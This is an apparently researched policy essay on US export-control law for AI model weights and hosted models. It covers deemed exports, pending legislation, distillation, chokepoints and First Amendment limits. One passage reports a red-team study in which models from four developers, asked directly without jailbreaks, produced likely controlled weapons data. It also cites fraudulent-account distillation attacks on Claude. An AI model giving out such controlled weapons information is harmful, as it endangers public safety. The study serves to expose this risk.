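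The breadth of the emerging-technology power also favours the government. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's commentary, Loveless (2026) finds the government's case persuasive. Loveless argues that export controls have long covered intangible technology, and that a cautious official should stop the possible deemed export first and settle the technical dispute later. This assumes there was a deemed export to stop. Section 4817 authorises controls on the export, re-export or in-country transfer of technology. Commerce has wide discretion over which technologies to control, but that discretion does not turn use of a service into any of those transactions.

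Commerce therefore had a much firmer basis for restricting foreign engineers who could open the weights than for restricting customers. BIS has since regulated some remote use without calling it an export, by controlling the shipment of chips in its November 2026 rule on data centres. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule does not entirely overturn the agency's old position on remote access.

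### The lawsuit and the bill

A court might have settled the question if the controls had lasted longer. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in the federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from controls under a different law, the one behind most US economic sanctions.

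Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The court therefore did not rule on whether using a hosted model is an export.

Congress has considered giving BIS the power explicitly. The Remote Access Security Act would let the agency regulate remote access to controlled items as a category alongside exports, re-exports and transfers, and issue licences and impose penalties for it. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026) and was still pending when the June letters were withdrawn. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

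Supporters of the bill mainly want to stop foreign adversaries from renting advanced chips they are not allowed to buy, the example given in FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have authority over remote access. A pending bill is weak evidence of what a 2018 statute means, since Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt, but BIS had taken the same view in its opinions for years. Even if the bill became law, BIS would still have to decide which models to control.

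### Four people and three sets of rules

Suppose an American company's closed-weight model met the criteria of 4E091 and was also named in the letter of 12 June. The table shows whether the company would have needed a licence for each of four people, and whether it would need one in December 2026. The last row concerns a different, open-weight model. None of the four people works for a military or intelligence service or appears on a list of restricted parties.

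| Person | 4E091 as written | Letter of 12 June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign engineer on the permanent staff in San Francisco who can copy the weights | No, apart from the anti-terrorism control on Iran, Syria and North Korea | Yes | Generally no |
| Permanent resident doing the same job | No | No | No |
| Foreign user of the hosted model in Toronto | No | Yes | No |
| Foreign student using an open-weight model | No | No | No |

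The engineer is a permanent resident and therefore not a foreign person, so letting them copy the weights in San Francisco is not an export. Emailing the file to Toronto would be an ordinary export, and under 4E091 the company would have needed a licence or an exception. The student's model is outside the EAR because its developer has published the weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote 4E091 to control where copies of model weights went, and it did not restrict the use of hosted models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed the same requirement on a foreign engineer who could take a copy of the whole model and a user in Toronto who could only use the hosted version.

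### A public holding category

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could control models through ECCN 0Y521 once it has identified the technical features that concern it. BIS uses this temporary category for items it wants to control before it has settled on a permanent entry. The Y is a placeholder for the product group letter, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. A classification lasts one year unless BIS extends it, and an item not moved to another entry before it expires becomes EAR99.

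In January 2020, BIS used the category for AI software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images, to analyse satellite and aerial imagery automatically. The entry covered only software that let a user pick out examples of an object through a graphical interface, standardised their scale, colour and rotation, trained the network on them, and used the trained network to find the same kind of object in other images. BIS required a licence for every destination except Canada, and later extended the entry beyond its first year.

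Any developer could compare its product with that description, whereas only Anthropic received the June letter. A similar entry for frontier models would be harder to write. No short list of functions distinguishes a general-purpose model, so BIS would need a measure such as training computation or performance on hacking tests. BIS would also have to choose between the software and technology groups. The entry would affect users of hosted models only if BIS could also establish that their access was an export.

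## Do model weights behave like controllable technical data?

In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS called AI models "software programs" but listed their weights as technology. It could defend both choices by treating the code that implements a model's architecture as the program and the weights as information needed to operate it. But the same reasoning would make the maps in a navigation program technology.

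A blueprint does nothing until someone who understands it builds the object. The University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code* explains that programmers can read source code and learn from it, and that a computer can run it once a program called a compiler has turned it into object code. Weights resemble object code in that a computer can use them and people can't read them, but unlike object code they contain no instructions. Researchers have linked some patterns inside models to recognisable concepts, but nobody could learn to write an exploit by reading a trillion numbers.

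The table shows how the law would treat each kind of file if it were controlled and a company gave it to a foreign colleague in the United States.

| File | Can a person learn from reading it? | Does it work for someone who doesn't understand it? | Deemed export? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Yes | No | Yes, as technology |
| Source code | Yes | Yes, once compiled | Yes |
| Object code | Very little | Yes | No |
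| Model weights | Very little | Yes, with the architecture and enough computing power | Yes if they are technology, no if they count as object code |

The EAR's concept of a release also fits weights badly. A visitor who is shown a drawing may learn how to make a part, but would learn almost nothing from watching an engineer scroll through a file of weights. The danger is that the visitor leaves with a copy. An entry written for weights could simply control copying, but BIS borrowed a category based on what a person learns.

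With ECCN 4E091 gone, whether a specialised model is classified as software or technology also affects which test it has to meet. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes that states may use either classification for AI models. Under international control lists, software generally qualifies if the list describes it or if its developer "specially designed or modified" it for a listed item. Technology must be "required" for the item's controlled performance. A general chatbot would rarely meet either test, but a model that a defence company trained on its own radar measurements might. SIPRI suggests looking at how a developer selected and labelled the training data, since those choices often reflect what the model is meant to do.

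### Copying, skill and custody

A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. Sending it over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 2.2 hours. The copy is perfect, and the owner still has the original, so a theft may go unnoticed.

Weapons know-how spreads much more slowly. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories and found that they relied heavily on tacit knowledge, the judgement and skill they had learned by working with experienced colleagues and could not fully write down. Other countries' bomb programmes supported this finding. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but it still needed about four years to test one, longer than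 the Manhattan Project had taken. Britain needed about five years from its decision to build a bomb, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

Some of that delay came from the need to build reactors and produce plutonium, so tacit knowledge doesn't explain all of it. Training a frontier model also takes a great deal of tacit skill, but the finished weights let people without that skill use its results. A recipient can run the model with freely available software and ordinary engineering ability. The recipient does not gain the ability to train the next model, and the transfer of that kind of ability was the Bucy report's main concern.

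Weights need hardware to run. Eight Nvidia H200 chips together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold the trillion-parameter model with little room for its working data. A spy agency or a criminal group could obtain a server or two of that size. Serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies at once, takes a data centre. Chip controls therefore limit how widely a thief can use stolen weights, but are unlikely to stop the thief from running them.

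Weights are easier to keep secret than ideas. An engineer who changes jobs can remember ideas, but can't memorise a terabyte of weights. BIS judged in 2025 that developers held the most advanced closed weights closely, so a regulator would have had only a few companies to inspect. It could have checked where they stored the files, who could copy them and how fast data could leave, as the conditions of License Exception AIA would have required.

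Intangible transfers are harder to police than shipments of goods because, as SIPRI points out, authorities can't see them at a border and must rely on audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Weights can also be stolen from a developer that never meant to export them. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing staff to compromising hardware. A licence requirement gives a company a legal reason to guard against these attacks, but does not itself prevent them.

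### When the developer publishes the weights

A developer gives up custody of a model by publishing it, because the EAR's exclusion for published material then applies and anyone can keep a copy. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities. The gap may be wider or narrower for other abilities.

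Most of the capable open-weight models Hedlin lists come from Chinese developers, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. An American rule against publishing weights would not bind those companies in practice. Even a rule aimed at American developers would have to apply before release, because published weights "are shared globally in minutes", as the AI reporter Tony Peng puts it. A Tech Policy Press contributor who quotes Peng nevertheless argues that governments must find a way to restrict open models that fail safety reviews. By contrast, a Just Security essay against blanket bans on software exports predicts that controls on open models will be "porous and ineffective" and recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risks.

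Some critics conclude that denying access to American models backfires. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) cite data from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. They report that Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. They also note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order against Anthropic and promoted it as a model without borders. But OpenRouter attracts developers who switch between models, so its figures don't represent all AI use. The order also can't have caused Z.ai to build a model it released a day later, though it clearly gave the company a selling point.

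China's government could restrict this route. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping endorsed open source in a July speech but also called for "security and controllability", and argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. The same month, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Such restrictions would affect future models but not copies people have already downloaded.

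### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can also gain some of a closed model's abilities by distillation, without obtaining its weights. DeepSeek demonstrated this in its 2025 paper on R1, a model that works through problems step by step. Its researchers trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. One model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent of the problems on the AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47 per cent when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, without R1's examples.

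DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could use its full reasoning. Companies selling closed models often hide most of the reasoning, which leaves outsiders with less to copy, but some still try. In February 2026, Anthropic said three Chinese developers had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in what it called distillation attacks. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

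These are one company's figures about its competitors, and they measure how much the competitors queried its models, not how much their own models improved. If the average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of a 15-trillion-token training set. A competitor therefore still needs its own capable base model. But carefully chosen examples can teach a base model a great deal, as R1's did, and guarding the weights does not prevent this. The company that hosts the model has to detect the accounts and close them. Whether export law could help depends on whether access to a hosted model is a release, which is disputed.

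### Answers that are themselves controlled

A model's answer can be controlled technology whether or not its weights are controlled. The EAR and the ITAR define controlled information by its content and purpose, so it makes no difference whether an engineer or a model wrote it. Working with an ITAR expert, the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers direct questions about several categories of weapons and military equipment, without using jailbreaks. It reported in Just Security that each model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

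The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, and they withheld the categories to avoid giving readers a guide. The results therefore show that the legal problem exists, but not that the answers would help anyone make a weapon. An answer that gets an essential detail wrong may not be "necessary" for making the item.

The institute argues that the company running a closed model is the exporter, since the user only receives the information and the company decides who gets access. Civil liability is strict, so a user's trickery would not automatically excuse the company. The exclusion for published information does not always apply either. A model trained on public documents may combine them into instructions that nobody has published, and sending an answer to one customer is not publication.

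Screening answers is difficult for the company because classifying a single piece of information can take an expert hours, and users can disguise their nationality and location. The authors doubt any company could screen every answer perfectly, so they propose concentrating on the most sensitive subjects.

Companies have more control over their own staff. Foreign employees may use internal models that lack the public version's safeguards. The authors recommend the technology control plans that universities and defence contractors already use, with staff screening and logs of employees' queries. The problem extends to safety work, where even an informal discussion with foreign nationals about how a model could help weaponise anthrax might require a licence under the ITAR, according to an analysis in Lawfare.

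Much of this export control system does not reach open-weight models. If someone in another country downloads a model, runs it on a local computer, and asks it about missile guidance, no American company sends the answer.

### Where controls can still work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the premise that developers lose control of a model after publication. It argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints, the places where a government can interrupt a capability's spread.

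The properties of weights leave two points where a government could apply controls. Before publication, a few companies hold the file and can refuse to hand it over. After publication, millions of people can keep a copy, and a government has no practical way to find them all, but large-scale use still depends on advanced chips. A few companies make these chips, and data centres concentrate them in places an inspector can visit.

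Chips are an imperfect chokepoint. An August 2026 essay in Just Security questions whether American policy still relies on outdated assumptions about where the chokepoints are. Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and argue that chip controls may have sped up China's progress by pushing it to build cheaper, more independent systems. The narrowing gap is consistent with their argument, but also with the controls having slowed China down. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that semiconductor controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead, so the government should combine targeted restrictions with investment in innovation.

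The best reply to the claim that controls on weights are futile is that delay can be useful. BIS wanted time to understand the risks of each generation and develop protections before the weights spread, and never expected 4E091 to keep frontier abilities secret forever. It applied similar reasoning to chips, limiting certain approved data-centre operators so that their clusters would be about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size needed for the most advanced models.

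Suppose a closed model becomes good at finding software flaws in January and an open one matches it between May and August. During those four to seven months, the closed model's developer can help software companies find and repair flaws in widely used programs. The delay is valuable even though it is shorter than the year BIS had in mind. It helps much less with organisations that take years to update their systems, or with biological risks for which a defence may take a long time to develop. If nobody uses the time to work on protection, the control only postpones the harm.

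Congress requires a similar weighing of costs and benefits before Commerce identifies an emerging technology for control. Cremean explains that officials must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread. Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would fail this test, and favors keeping any future controls narrow. The case for control is strongest for closed frontier weights, because foreigners can't yet download an equivalent.

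### Are weights speech?

A rule that required developers to get permission before publishing weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before a court has found it unlawful. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a controlled export.

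Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The government told him he needed a licence. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, did not set a firm deadline for every decision and did not allow judicial review. The panel ruled only on source code and did not address object code. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before that happened. The withdrawn opinion is influential but not binding.

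Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The government would let him export the code in a printed book but required a licence for the electronic version. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. It also held that courts must consider what code does, and called for intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must serve an important interest without burdening more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the controls met that standard.

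Weights have a weaker claim to protection than the code in these cases. Bernstein's colleagues could read his program and discuss the idea behind it. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights differ because they function mainly as machine-readable instructions. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a limit on sharing dangerous weights targets their function rather than their expression, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code. In 2001, for example, the Second Circuit accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it.

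The opposing case starts with training data. An article in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be "pure speech", though it concedes that the point is contestable. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Publishing weights also lets researchers study a model and communicate their findings, much as Bernstein's code did. This seems a better argument than the one from training data, since a file doesn't become speech merely because someone made it from books.

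Even if the First Amendment protects a model's answers, that would not settle whether it protects the model's weights. In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, Barthold (2026) thinks most current proposals to restrict what AI systems tell people are unconstitutional. Salib, a law professor, argues that the answers are not protected speech because neither the developer nor the user is communicating through them. But Salib also argues that courts must still apply a milder form of review to rules on tools people use for speech. On that view, weights might receive some protection as a tool, as loudspeakers do.

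The government's two legal positions on weights are in tension. It has to call weights technology, a kind of information, to treat a foreign engineer's access to them in San Francisco as a deemed export. But it could better defend a ban on publishing them by arguing that they are machinery, more like object code, and convey nothing to a human reader. The EAR's categories don't decide constitutional questions, but opposing lawyers would quote one argument against the other.

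*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building First Amendment safeguards into any regime that licenses weights, without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. The usual standard for such safeguards comes from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court film censorship case that the *Bernstein* panel applied. Under *Freedman*, the censor may hold up a film only briefly, must go to court to keep it off the screen and must prove that the law allows the ban. Other cases require clear criteria, so that officials can't refuse a licence because they dislike the speaker.

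For model weights, these safeguards would require a published test for dangerous models, a short deadline for decisions and a prompt hearing at which the government had to justify a refusal. ECCN 4E091 had fairly clear criteria, but its presumption of denial for most destinations put the burden on the applicant. It avoided most of the constitutional difficulty by excluding open-weight models. If a regime covered publication, Congress would also need to provide for prompt court review, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts licensing decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging agencies. Exporters can still bring constitutional claims.
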